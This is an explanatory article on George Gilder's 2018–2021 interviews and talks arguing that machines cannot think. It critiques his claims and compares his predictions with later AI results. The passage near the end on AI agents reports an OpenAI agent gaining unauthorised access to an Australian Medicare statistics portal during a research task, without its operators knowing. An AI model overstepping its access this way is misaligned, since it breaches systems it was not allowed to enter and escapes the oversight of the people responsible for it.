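# George Gilder's interviews and talks on artificial intelligence, 2018 to 2021

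## Who is George Gilder, and where did he make his case about AI?

George Gilder, born in New York in 1939, is an American writer on economics and technology. Between 2018 and 2021 he promoted two books, *Life After Google* and *Gaming AI*, in interviews, podcasts and conference talks. He argued that machines cannot think, that fears of an AI smarter than people are a delusion, and that AI will create work rather than end it. He came to the subject from economics and is not a computer scientist, but he had a reputation for having predicted the smartphone.

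Gilder first became famous for *Wealth and Poverty* (1981), a best-selling defence of supply-side economics, the theory that lower taxes raise output by rewarding people who work and invest. Ronald Reagan cited Gilder more than any other living author, according to Mind Matters' *George Gilder talks tech at World News Daily* (2018). In 1990 Gilder and his Harvard roommate Bruce Chapman founded the Discovery Institute, a conservative think tank in Seattle. It became the main organization promoting intelligent design, the claim that living things show evidence of a designer, which the scientific community rejects. Gilder still works there as director of its Technology and Democracy Project, according to Mind Matters (2025). The Claremont Review of Books (2026) put his essay "How Progress Ends" on the cover of its summer issue.

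People listened to Gilder on technology because of forecasts he made in the early 1990s. In *Life After Television* (1990) he predicted that networked personal computers would displace broadcast television. Peter Robinson opened his 2018 Hoover Institution interview with a prediction he credited to that book, that the computer of the future would be "as portable as your watch and as personal as your wallet", and would recognise speech and navigate streets. A Fourmilab review of *Life After Google* traces the line to speeches Gilder gave a few years after *Life After Television*. The most definite printed version is in that book's 1994 revised edition, where he wrote that the most common personal computer of the next decade would be "a digital cellular phone with an IP address". The iPhone went on sale in 2007, so he was right about the device but somewhat early on the date.

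Some of his predictions were wrong. In 1990, as the Fourmilab review recalls, he expected computer networks to spare people any advertising they had not chosen. He also expected endless choice of programmes to free viewers from the lowest common denominator, and when Robinson suggested that this had not happened, he conceded that he had been partly wrong. In both cases he foresaw the equipment but misjudged what companies and customers would do with it. His record on equipment is mixed too. In *The Silicon Eye* (2005) he followed a company that hoped its image sensor would make every existing camera and cell phone obsolete, which it did not. These mistakes don't settle whether he is right about AI, but his predictions about Google's business and about jobs depend on how people use technology, which he has found harder to predict than the technology itself.

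### The two books

*Life After Google* (2018) is mostly about the internet. Google gives its products away and earns its money from advertising, and Gilder thinks this will ruin it. He argues that without prices and paying customers, a company cannot learn what people value and has little reason to protect their data. He also cites what he calls Bell's Law, after the computer engineer Gordon Bell, under which computing power grows a hundredfold to a thousandfold about every ten years and requires a new architecture. He thinks the era of giant data centres began around 2006 and was due to end. Its successor would be the "cryptocosm", his word for an internet and economy built on blockchains, in which people hold their own data and identities. He brings AI into the book through what he calls Google Marxism, the belief that today's technology is the final human achievement and leaves only wealth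 to distribute. Robinson told viewers that AI was not the book's central point. The economist Arnold Kling, in *The Prophet of Google's Doom*, recommended the book but doubted that tiny online payments, which blockchains might make easier to collect, would replace advertising.

*Gaming AI* (2020), about fifty pages long, is devoted entirely to that side topic. Kadykalo (2021), in *Artifical Intelligence and Future of Human Jobs*, goes through it chapter by chapter. Gilder starts with Alan Turing's codebreaking in the Second World War, then turns to the programs that beat human champions at chess and Go. He lists six assumptions that he says AI enthusiasts make without examining them: that a computer can model a brain; that more data always helps; that symbols in a machine reliably match the things they stand for; that the same inputs always produce the same outputs; that people respond only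 to immediate physical forces; and that time comes in objective, discrete steps. Go fits these assumptions because the game consists only of the board and stones, but driving does not, because a self-driving car meets fog, ice and animals that no stored map contains. Gilder concludes that AI "poses no threat" to the human brain, and he expects it to take over routine work and help people with creative work. Investing by the Books' *Gilder, George* gave the book a favourable grade; the reviewer hoped Gilder was right but left open whether he was.

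### Singularity, superintelligence and blockchain

Both books argue against the singularity. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works at Google and a friend of Gilder's, uses the word for a time when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and people merge with it. He dates it to 2045. In a television interview that Fox News (2018) transcribed, Gilder described a harsher version, in which computers exceed human minds "on all dimensions" and then design new machines in a cascade that leaves humans far behind. He left out the merging, which Kurzweil thinks will let people keep up.

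Superintelligence is a simpler idea. It means an AI that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task. It doesn't involve a set date or people merging with machines, so a person can think superintelligence is possible, and dangerous, while dismissing Kurzweil's timetable. Gilder rejects both ideas because he believes every machine depends on a human mind outside it.

Gilder had an accidental part in the history of these fears. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired*, Bill Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Joy traced his alarm to the day in 1998 when he ran into Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Both men were there to speak at Gilder's Telecosm conference.

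A blockchain is a shared record of transactions, copied across many computers and very hard to alter. The computers add entries in batches. Each batch carries a mathematical fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone who changed an old entry would have to redo every later batch and get the network to accept the result. The technique arrived with Bitcoin, the digital currency that someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto described in 2008. It stops people from spending the same electronic coin twice, even though no bank keeps the records.

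Gilder's explanation on Fox is a little muddled. He said that a hacker who breaks into one computer gains only what that computer holds, but he also said, correctly, that every node, meaning each computer that keeps the record, carries the entire chain. He said that a thief would have to capture 51 percent of the nodes to defraud the network, but that figure refers to computing power, not the number of machines. In Bitcoin, the copies of the chain are public, and the design protects the record from tampering, not from being read. This matters to the promise of *Life After Google*, because a blockchain alone does not let people keep their data to themselves, and they would also need encryption with keys that they hold.

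### The Asilomar conference

Gilder associated the fear of AI with a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, organised it. According to the programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), a two-day workshop for the institute's grant recipients preceded two and a half days of conference. IIIM (2017), an Icelandic AI institute whose director attended, counted 150 participants. They began with economics and jobs, then discussed whether and when anyone would build human-level AI, and later spent an afternoon on a session called "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?". Its panel included Elon Musk, Kurzweil, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind. The last morning covered law and ethics.

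The meeting produced 23 principles for AI research. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers drew up a list from existing reports, surveyed the attendees, let small groups rewrite the wording on site, and then polled everyone. Each principle on the final list had the support of at least 90 percent of participants.

In *Life After Google*, Gilder writes that the technologists gathered "to alert the world to the dire threat posed by, well, by themselves". That description fits part of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Principle 21 calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks", and principle 22 for strict controls on AI that improves or copies itself. But the preamble promises "amazing opportunities", and 18 of the 23 principles deal with nearer matters such as research funding,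 privacy, legal transparency and autonomous weapons. Not all the signers shared the alarm. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, objected that talk of imminent superhuman AI distracted from job loss, which worried him much more.

Gilder does disagree with principle 19, which warns against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". He told Robinson that a thinking machine is impossible in principle, which is a very strong assumption of that kind.

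He also told Robinson that Musk "essentially funded" the conference. Conn thanks Musk as one of five sponsors, along with Alexander Tamas, Jaan Tallinn, the Open Philanthropy Project and the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines. She gives no amounts, so Musk may have paid the largest share. Her list of participants complicates Gilder's account too. It includes Google's co-founder Larry Page, as he would expect, and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, whom Gilder called one of the great entrepreneurs of history in the same interview.

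### The appearances and who ran them

The first interviews came within weeks of the publication of *Life After Google*. World News Daily ran one in three parts in August 2018, as Mind Matters noted at the time. Some of the later interviewers already liked Gilder's work. Robinson called him an old friend and had read him for 35 years. Mark Levin, the conservative host of the Fox programme, told Gilder that *Wealth and Poverty* had greatly influenced him. Four days after Robinson recorded his interview, the *Wall Street Journal* ran its own, *Sage Against the Machine*, by Tunku Varadarajan (2018). The economist David Henderson, who quoted long stretches of it on Econlib, refers to Varadarajan as a colleague at Hoover, which was also Robinson's institution. The same autumn, Gilder addressed the annual meeting of the American Institute for Economic Research, and the Busch School of Business (2018)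 at the Catholic University of America announced him as a keynote speaker at a conference on the dignity of work.

From 2019, Gilder spoke at venues closer to his own institution, the Discovery Institute. Mind Matters' *The Threat, Promise, and Limits of AI* (2018) had announced the institute's new research centre, the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, led by Robert J. Marks, a professor of computer engineering at Baylor University. The announcement opened by asking whether people are unique creatures or "meat-clad robots", and the institute clearly preferred the first answer. The Center officially launched on 11 July 2018, the date William Dembski gives for his launch remarks in *How Humans Can Thrive in a World of Increasing Automation*. The "Dallas launch" of 2019, where Gilder spoke on a panel about machines and jobs, was therefore a second event for a Center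 already at work.

Gilder himself hosted the next event, COSM, a three-day technology summit at a hotel in Bellevue, near Seattle. In his report on it, he calls it "my COSM conference". The speakers included the investor Peter Thiel, the former Microsoft research chief Craig Mundie and the US government's chief technology officer. Dembski, by then a member of Discovery's board, also spoke.

Discovery's own press published *Gaming AI* the following year, and the Bradley Center publishes *Mind Matters*, the website and podcast where Gilder then discussed the book with Marks. The conversation filled four weekly episodes:

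- Mind Matters' *George Gilder on Gaming AI* (2020)
- Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence Gaming the Stock Market* (2020)
- Mind Matters' *George Gilder on Superintelligent AI* (2020)
- Mind Matters' *George Gilder on Blockchain and Carbon Computing* (2020)

The notes to each episode offered listeners the book for free. Marks already had a position on AI's limits when he interviewed Gilder. Mind Matters' *Are There Things About Human Beings That You Cannot Write Code For?* (2019) reports that on the Dallas panel he had answered yes to his own title question and named creativity as the best example. The last interview was again outside Discovery. Gilder spoke for an hour with Graham Walker, executive director of the free-market Independent Institute, which released the interview as *Artificial Intelligence Can't Think but It Can Transform the Economy* (2021).

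| Date | Occasion | With | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2018 (recorded) | *Uncommon Knowledge* | Peter Robinson | Hoover Institution |
| 1 September 2018 | Newspaper interview | Tunku Varadarajan | *Wall Street Journal* |
| 14 October 2018 | *Life, Liberty & Levin* | Mark Levin | Fox News |
| 2019, by April | Dallas launch of the Bradley Center | Jay Richards and Robert J. Marks | Discovery Institute |
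| October 2019 | COSM summit, Bellevue | Thiel, Mundie and others | Gilder as host |
| 22 October 2020 | *Mind Matters*, episode 105 | Robert J. Marks | Bradley Center, Discovery Institute |
| 29 October 2020 | *Mind Matters*, episode 106 | Robert J. Marks | Bradley Center, Discovery Institute |
| 5 November 2020 | *Mind Matters*, episode 107 | Robert J. Marks | Bradley Center, Discovery Institute |
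| 12 November 2020 | *Mind Matters*, episode 108 | Robert J. Marks | Bradley Center, Discovery Institute |
| 29 September 2021 | *Independent Conversations* | Graham Walker | Independent Institute |

Gilder or his own institute hosted six of these ten interviews and talks. Those six are weak evidence that he had persuaded anyone new, though that doesn't count against what he said at them.

Two later podcast episodes should not count as further appearances. Episode 143, which Mind Matters' *George Gilder* (2021) dates to 15 July 2021, consists of his remarks from the Dallas panel two years earlier. It therefore reflects his views before OpenAI released GPT-3, the language model that changed many people's expectations of AI in 2020.

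Episode 154 came out on 30 September 2021 and runs for 73 minutes. It is almost certainly a reissue of the four 2020 episodes, although the notes in Mind Matters' *George Gilder* do not call it one. Its topics follow the same order, from games and codebreaking through the stock market and superintelligence to blockchain and carbon computing. Together the four episodes run a little over 79 minutes, and cutting the repeated openings and closings would account for the difference. If so, the hour with Walker, released one day earlier, is the only new conversation from 2021 among these recordings.

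## Why did Gilder say a machine cannot think, and do his arguments hold?

Gilder believed that a thinking machine is impossible in principle, however powerful the hardware. He gave his reasons most fully to Robinson and Levin in 2018. He said that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing had proved that every computer depends on a mind outside it, and that Claude Shannon's theory of information ruled out creativity in machines. He also said that thinking comes from consciousness, which machines do not have. The mathematics does not support his claims about Gödel, Turing and Shannon. His view of consciousness is harder to refute, but it is a philosophical premise, and AI could be dangerous even if he is right about it.

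### What Gödel proved

Gödel was a 24-year-old logician in 1930, when he announced his incompleteness theorem at a conference in Königsberg. Many mathematicians then hoped to find one set of axioms from which they could prove or refute every mathematical statement. His theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of a precise language, some axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems. Suppose that such a system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Suppose also that a machine could list its axioms, and that it contains enough arithmetic, roughly the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. Then its language contains a statement that the system can neither prove nor refute. (J. Barkley Rosser gave the theorem this form in 1936. Gödel had assumed slightly more than consistency.)

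Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He then built a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in the system". A proof of it would make it false, so a consistent system has no such proof, and the sentence is true. Gilder was right to tell Robinson that this numbering anticipated software, since computers also store their programs as numbers.

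Gilder applied Gödel's incompleteness theorem too broadly. In the Hoover Institution interview he applied it to "any logical system whatsoever", and in the Fox News (2018) transcript to "any logical scheme, including a computer". But some logical systems are complete, meaning that every statement in their language can be proved or disproved. Mojżesz Presburger proved this in 1929 for arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, and Alfred Tarski later proved it for elementary geometry. Gilder also told Robinson, incorrectly, that Gödel had shown mathematics could not be "completely consistent". Gödel's second theorem says that a consistent system of the kind his theorems cover cannot prove its own consistency.

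Gilder's claim that a system depends on the propositions it cannot prove has a worse problem. Gödel's sentence is true but the system cannot prove it, and the rest of the system works without it. The system depends on its axioms, and it can prove each of those in one line by stating it. Someone has to choose the axioms, but that is also true of Presburger's complete system, and Euclid could have observed it without Gödel's theorem.

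Gilder also confused two different hopes. He told Robinson that the mathematicians at Königsberg dreamed of predicting the entire future from the past, that Gödel ended the dream, and that Google had revived it with big data. But the hope Gödel ended was about proofs, and his theorem would hold even in a universe where strict laws fixed every future event.

In his best argument, which does not rely on Gödel, Gilder told Levin that a human interpreter has to define every symbol a machine uses, so a machine that shuffles symbols means nothing by them. The philosopher John Searle made a careful version of this argument in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook so good that his written answers to Chinese questions look like a native speaker's. Searle argued that the man still does not understand Chinese, and neither does a computer that follows the same rules. Philosophers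 still disagree about whether he was right. But the man's answers are good even without understanding, so the argument does not limit what a machine can do.

### Turing's oracle

Gilder called the mind outside the machine an "oracle", a term he took from Turing. In 1936 Turing had described an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by fixed rules, and had proved that no such machine can answer certain questions. The best-known example is whether a given program will ever stop. In a 1939 paper based on his Princeton dissertation, he asked how far mathematicians could get past the limits set by Gödel's theorem by repeatedly adding unprovable truths as new axioms. In one short passage he imagined a machine that could consult an oracle, which would correctly answer a class of questions that no machine can settle. He said almost nothing about what the oracle was, except that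 it "cannot be a machine". He then showed that even a machine with an oracle cannot answer some questions about machines of its own kind. Computer scientists still use the idea to compare how hard different unsolvable problems are.

So Turing's oracle does not write programs, and ordinary computers run without one. Gilder may have had in mind Turing's remark that an oracle cannot be a machine, but people are not oracles in Turing's sense either. Turing's paper on oracles shows that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is the kind of question an oracle would answer at once. Mathematicians took from 1859 to 2026 to answer it, and they eventually had a machine's help. Turing's 1936 paper does mention a machine closer to Gilder's idea, which stops and waits for an outside operator to make a choice, but Turing put it aside and did his main work with machines that run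 by themselves.

### Lucas, Penrose and the reply to them

Other writers have made a more serious case from Gödel's theorem. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas published one in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose a machine can prove exactly what some mathematician can. The machine corresponds to a formal system, which, if consistent, cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. But the mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true. The mathematician can therefore do something the machine cannot, which contradicts the supposition. If this works against every machine, no machine can match the human mind.

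The usual reply, which Hilary Putnam made to an earlier version of the argument in 1960, is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the mathematician must know that the system is consistent. Nobody knows this about a system that captures everything a human mathematician believes, and mathematicians have been wrong about simpler ones. Gottlob Frege trusted his foundation for arithmetic until 1902, when Bertrand Russell wrote to him about a contradiction in it.

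Turing had a similar doubt. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) he accepted that every particular machine has limits, but pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of them. He had also noticed that the theorems apply only to machines that never make mistakes. "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent," he told the London Mathematical Society in 1947. Today's language models produce guesses, make mistakes and correct them, so Gödel's theorem doesn't apply directly to their answers. Gilder told Levin that nothing in AI had refuted the insights of Turing and Gödel. But Turing drew the opposite conclusion from Gilder's, and expected that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking.

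The cryptocurrency critic David Gerard, in *Creationism on the Blockchain*, a scathing review of *Life After Google*, treats the argument from Gödel as the real point of the book. Robinson had called AI a side topic, but Gerard reports that Gilder confirmed this reading in an interview with the conservative news site WorldNetDaily (WND). In Gerard's summary, Gilder argues that Gödel, Turing and Shannon proved that creativity requires a human consciousness, which comes from God. Gerard writes that they "proved nothing of the sort". He relies on the logician Torkel Franzén, who observes in his guide to the misuse of Gödel's theorem that human thought has no formally defined language, axioms or rules of inference, so applying the theorem to it makes no sense.

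Robinson suggested that, according to Gödel, no human system of thought can do without some reality outside itself, and Gilder told him that was correct. Franzén's point refutes this, but it is less effective against Gilder's claim about machines, because a computer program is a precise set of rules. However, a program that translates Spanish or looks for faults in software does not need to derive every truth of arithmetic, so missing one does not make it worse at its task.

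### Surprise, randomness and information

Gilder's argument from Shannon starts with a sound definition. He told Robinson that information is surprise, the unexpected bits in a message. He then said that surprise is the essence of human creativity, while a surprise in a machine is a breakdown. Programmers who add randomness to make a machine look creative only make things worse, he said, because "randomness is minus information". Gerard warns that when Gilder speaks of information theory he means a creationist version developed at the Discovery Institute. In this interview, at least, Gilder used Shannon's own definition, and the problem is how he applied it.

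Shannon measured the information in an outcome by how improbable it was. An outcome with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, and the average over all outcomes is the entropy. A fair coin carries 1 bit per toss. If a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, heads carries 0.15 bits and tails 3.32, so the average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. A coin with two heads carries none. The more random the coin, the more information each toss carries, so by the definition Gilder had just given, randomness adds information.

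But Gilder was right in one sense, because randomness that corrupts a message does subtract information. Suppose that someone sends 1,000 fair coin tosses, coded as ones and zeros, down a noisy line that flips 10 percent of them. About 100 arrive wrong, and the receiver doesn't know which. In Shannon's theory, that uncertainty removes about 0.47 bits per symbol, the entropy of a coin that lands on one side 90 percent of the time. The line therefore delivers only about 0.53 bits per symbol, where a noiseless one would deliver 1.

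AI systems mostly use randomness to produce varied outputs, so there is no original message for the noise to spoil. A language model can choose at random among likely next words, and a program can generate many different attempts at a problem and test each one. Picking the one attempt in 1,024 that passes a test takes 10 bits of information, and the test provides them. Shannon's measure also has little to do with creativity. A page of random letters has higher entropy than a page of Shakespeare, and Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his theory.

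Gilder could have made a better argument from the work of Gregory Chaitin, a mathematician on whom, as Gerard notes, he relies heavily, but it would count equally against creativity in mathematicians. Chaitin measures the information in a text by the length of the shortest program that prints it. It is a theorem that, by this measure, a deterministic machine can never put out more information than its program and input contain, apart from a small fixed allowance. But a short program could also find a proof of any provable statement by trying every possible proof in order of length, though it might run for longer than the age of the universe. So by Chaitin's measure, even the greatest proof adds almost nothing to the axioms and the statement it proves.

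In 1950 Turing answered Ada Lovelace's 1843 claim that Charles Babbage's planned computer had no pretensions to originate anything. He wrote that machines took him by surprise "with great frequency", usually because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He thought that people who found this impossible were mistakenly assuming, as philosophers and mathematicians often do, that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. People can write a program's rules, or the procedure that trains it, without knowing what the program will do.

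### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A much better example than Turing's came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns how the prime numbers thin out as numbers grow. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Riemann had connected this pattern to the behaviour of what is now called the Riemann zeta function. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

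The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several checking programs had accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false result, but that proof is relative to set theory because, by Gödel's theorem, no system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The checkers do depend on something outside them, as Gilder would expect, but in this case it is another formal system.

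*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude towards the corresponding situation for the real problem. He writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". An older proof of a related result used a tool that is hard to find among the whole numbers, so the two drew on ideas from the simplified setting and tried a chain of operations called theta lifts instead. Claude suggested a length for the chain that Alpöge expected to make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs. The proof also surprised forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, who a week earlier had expected it around 2035.

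Nothing had broken down. Anthropic had already seen a smaller case in August 2026, when it asked Claude to try to settle the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it found a new result about the zeta function along the way. Anthropic wrote that such models can extend mathematicians' ideas in "sometimes surprising ways".

Gilder could answer that Alpöge was the oracle, since Alpöge chose the problem and the approach and guided Claude for months. But Gilder claimed that the creativity always comes from outside the machine, and Alpöge says some of the most surprising steps came from Claude. His account calls for some caution, because he works for the company that makes Claude and the Lean check covers the proof, not who thought of what. Other results needed even less guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report in *Quanta Magazine* that OpenAI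 released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt. If the person who types the question counts as the source of the creativity, then the claim that machines need an oracle means only that someone has to ask the question.

### Does consciousness produce thinking?

Gilder's last argument was about consciousness, and it doesn't depend on mathematics, although he often presented it as if it did. "Thinking doesn't produce consciousness," he said. "Consciousness produces thinking." He told Robinson that Ray Kurzweil's book *How to Create a Mind* was a brilliant account of how to build a good speech recogniser, but that Kurzweil had dismissed consciousness as a side effect of computation.

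Gilder was right that nobody has shown why faster computation should produce consciousness, and many philosophers with no religious motive doubt that it would. But neither Gödel nor Shannon proved anything about consciousness, so Gilder needs another argument for the claim. In the passages that Gerard quotes from *Life After Google*, he argues that a machine "by definition lacks consciousness" because it belongs to a determinist order and cannot surprise or be surprised. Gerard objects that Gilder has defined consciousness as whatever a machine cannot have. Gilder's underlying belief is religious. He told Levin that human minds are creative in the image of their creator, and he told Robinson that Gödel had feared his theorem might prove the existence of God. Gödel later drafted a logical proof of God's existence, but it does not use incompleteness.

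If Gilder means that only conscious activity counts as thinking, he may be right, but then a machine could help prove the Riemann hypothesis without thinking, and we can't infer what machines can do from whether they think. If he means that certain feats require consciousness, we can test the claim. Each time a machine performs one of them, he must either drop it from the list or accept that the machine is conscious, which he would hardly want to do. Even people sometimes solve problems without consciously working on them. Henri Poincaré recalled that the key to a problem about a new class of functions came to him as he stepped onto a bus, though nothing he had just been thinking about had prepared him for it.

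### Could a machine that cannot think be dangerous?

Levin asked Gilder whether people who understood technology had anything to fear from it, and Gilder said no. That would not follow even if everything else he said were true. The case that AI is dangerous depends on what a system can do and what it is aiming at, not on whether it is conscious. Gerard, who doesn't seem to share the worry, describes it as the fear of a machine with human-level intelligence but without human values, which then rapidly makes itself more intelligent and more powerful. A guided missile has an aim in the relevant sense, since it keeps correcting its course towards a target, and it is dangerous even though it feels nothing.

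The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued along these lines after the Riemann proof, in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces. He expected the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing that it had enriched a million tons of uranium to 15 percent, which is below weapons grade but shows that the process works. Someone could reasonably doubt that skill at proofs will carry over so easily to other work, but that doubt is about capability, and Gilder's view of consciousness has no bearing on it.

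Gilder's other reply was to agree with Robinson that AI is a tool, which still has to be held in a human hand. A tool can do harm in the wrong or careless hands. The newer difficulty is with AI agents, programs that carry out a task by choosing and taking many steps by themselves. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese announced that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access in June to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent had opened both public and non-public files. It was working on a health research task at the time, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

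The damage seems to have been small. Albanese said that investigators did not believe the agent had reached any personal information, and OpenAI's own review found no evidence that it had opened patient records (Compton, 2026, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*). Gilder could fairly say that a breach of a statistics portal is very far from a machine takeover, and that OpenAI remains responsible for what its agent did, as it would be for any other tool. But OpenAI learned of the break-in only afterwards, so nobody was holding the tool in the sense that Robinson meant.

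## What did he say AI could and could not do, and what has happened since?

Gilder praised AI programs that beat people at well-defined tasks, and denied only that this success would carry over to the open world or put people out of work. By late 2026 he looked right about protein folding, and mass unemployment had not occurred. But AI had become much more general than he expected, and companies were building more of the giant data centres whose end he had announced in 2018.

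### Games, maps and territories

Gilder told Marks in October 2020 that people who think AI will overtake the brain keep citing its victories at chess and Go. Mind Matters' *Why Is AI a Key Battleground in Philosophy and Religion?* prints part of the conversation, in which he answers that games are a special case because in Go "the symbols and the objects are the same". In his terms, symbols are the map and the things they stand for are the territory.

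Gilder argued that outside games, symbols are only labels, which human minds have to apply to reality. In Go, a computer can store the whole position on the board as a list of 361 entries, one for each point, marked empty, black or white. Changing an entry makes a move, so the program can play millions of real practice games in its own memory. By contrast, deleting roadworks from a street map does not clear the road. Mind Matters added the example of an election campaign, where the polling figures are the map and the voters who answer the door are the territory.

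Gilder was right that a win at Go is weak evidence about anything outside Go. But machines don't have to fail where map and territory differ, because a machine with cameras or other instruments can check its map against the world and correct it. He also made the victories sound too easy by attributing them to billions of cycles a second. Speed explains much of the result in chess, where IBM's Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions a second, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). But Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and fast computers kept losing to professionals until DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to judge positions from examples and practice.

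In a 2021 interview with the investor William Martin for Raging Capital Ventures, Gilder added software and mathematics to the fields in which "the symbols are the territory". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore doesn't count against this argument, though it may count against his claims about creativity. The exception for software is a large one, because software controls so much of the physical world. Gilder also told Martin that C. S. Peirce in the 1920s, Turing in the 1940s and Searle in the 1990s had proved that shuffling symbols has little to do with meaning. But Peirce died in 1914, and Searle's Chinese room is a thought experiment from 1980, not a proof.

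### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take years. In his report on COSM, Gilder relayed Craig Mundie's news that AlphaGo had moved on to this problem. Gilder wrote that it had found some 33 correct shapes out of 40, while unaided humans found two or three. He took this as proof that computers "can explore any deterministic regime at gigahertz speeds", but added that the world and human minds are not deterministic. He repeated the figures in *Gaming AI*, in a passage that appears in Mind Matters' *If AlphaFold Is a Product of Design, Maybe Our Bodies Are Too* (2020). He also called the result the most significant biotech invention since CRISPR, the gene-editing method.

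The figures are wrong, although DeepMind did lead. It entered the 2018 CASP contest with AlphaFold, a different system from AlphaGo. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) reports that AlphaFold reached high accuracy on 24 of the 43 hardest protein sections, for which similar known structures gave little or no help. The next best method did so on 14. The competitors were 97 research groups using their own software, not unaided humans. Gilder's "two or three" may come from a different count, like the one in TOP500's *DeepMind stops playing games debuts AI software for predicting protein structures*, which reported that AlphaFold gave the most accurate structure for 25 of 43 proteins and the second-placed team for 3. That count shows how often each team beat the others, not how many structures it predicted correctly.

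Protein folding also fits badly with what Gilder said about games, because the string of letters that stands for a protein is not the protein. MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020) explains that the organisers of CASP release the sequences of about 100 proteins whose shapes laboratories have found but not yet published, and teams try to predict those shapes. This tests predictions made from symbols against the physical objects they stand for. Gilder avoided the difficulty by changing his criterion from whether symbols and objects coincide to whether the problem is deterministic.

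A protein has far too many possible shapes for AlphaFold to have succeeded by exploring them at gigahertz speeds. Instead, it learned from known structures to predict the distance between each pair of amino acids, as a spread of probabilities. It then adjusted the angles along the chain until the shape fitted those distances, which took 1,200 steps in one run that Senior and colleagues illustrate.

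Gilder's enthusiasm was better justified than his figures. On 30 November 2020, soon after his podcast episodes with Marks, DeepMind announced results from a much better version of AlphaFold. MedCity News (2020) reported a median score of 92.4 out of 100. The score is roughly the percentage of amino acids placed close to their correct positions. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

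### Driverless cars and hurricanes

Driving is a fairer test of the map and territory argument, and Gilder chose it himself in *Gaming AI*. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, gives more than half a million driverless rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

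Gilder's argument does help explain how Waymo's cars go wrong. In November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) that the company had also issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one of which still had no fix. Waymo employs people who advise a car when it can't interpret a scene, and Gilder might call them its oracles. But human drivers misread the road too, and by Waymo's figures they get into injury crashes more than five times as often as its cars do.

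A hurricane is even less like a board game, because nobody can measure the whole atmosphere and small errors in the starting data grow quickly. Yet DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) compared the model with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center for the season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths up to 30 percent better than the official forecasts five days ahead, and predicted their strength about as well.

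Gilder thought AI could work only where the same inputs always produce the same outputs. But DeepMind's forecasting system generates dozens of possible outcomes for each storm, a sensible way to handle weather that nobody can predict exactly. Human forecasters still issue the official forecast and use the model as a tool, which Gilder would approve of.

### Does the brain's efficiency set it apart?

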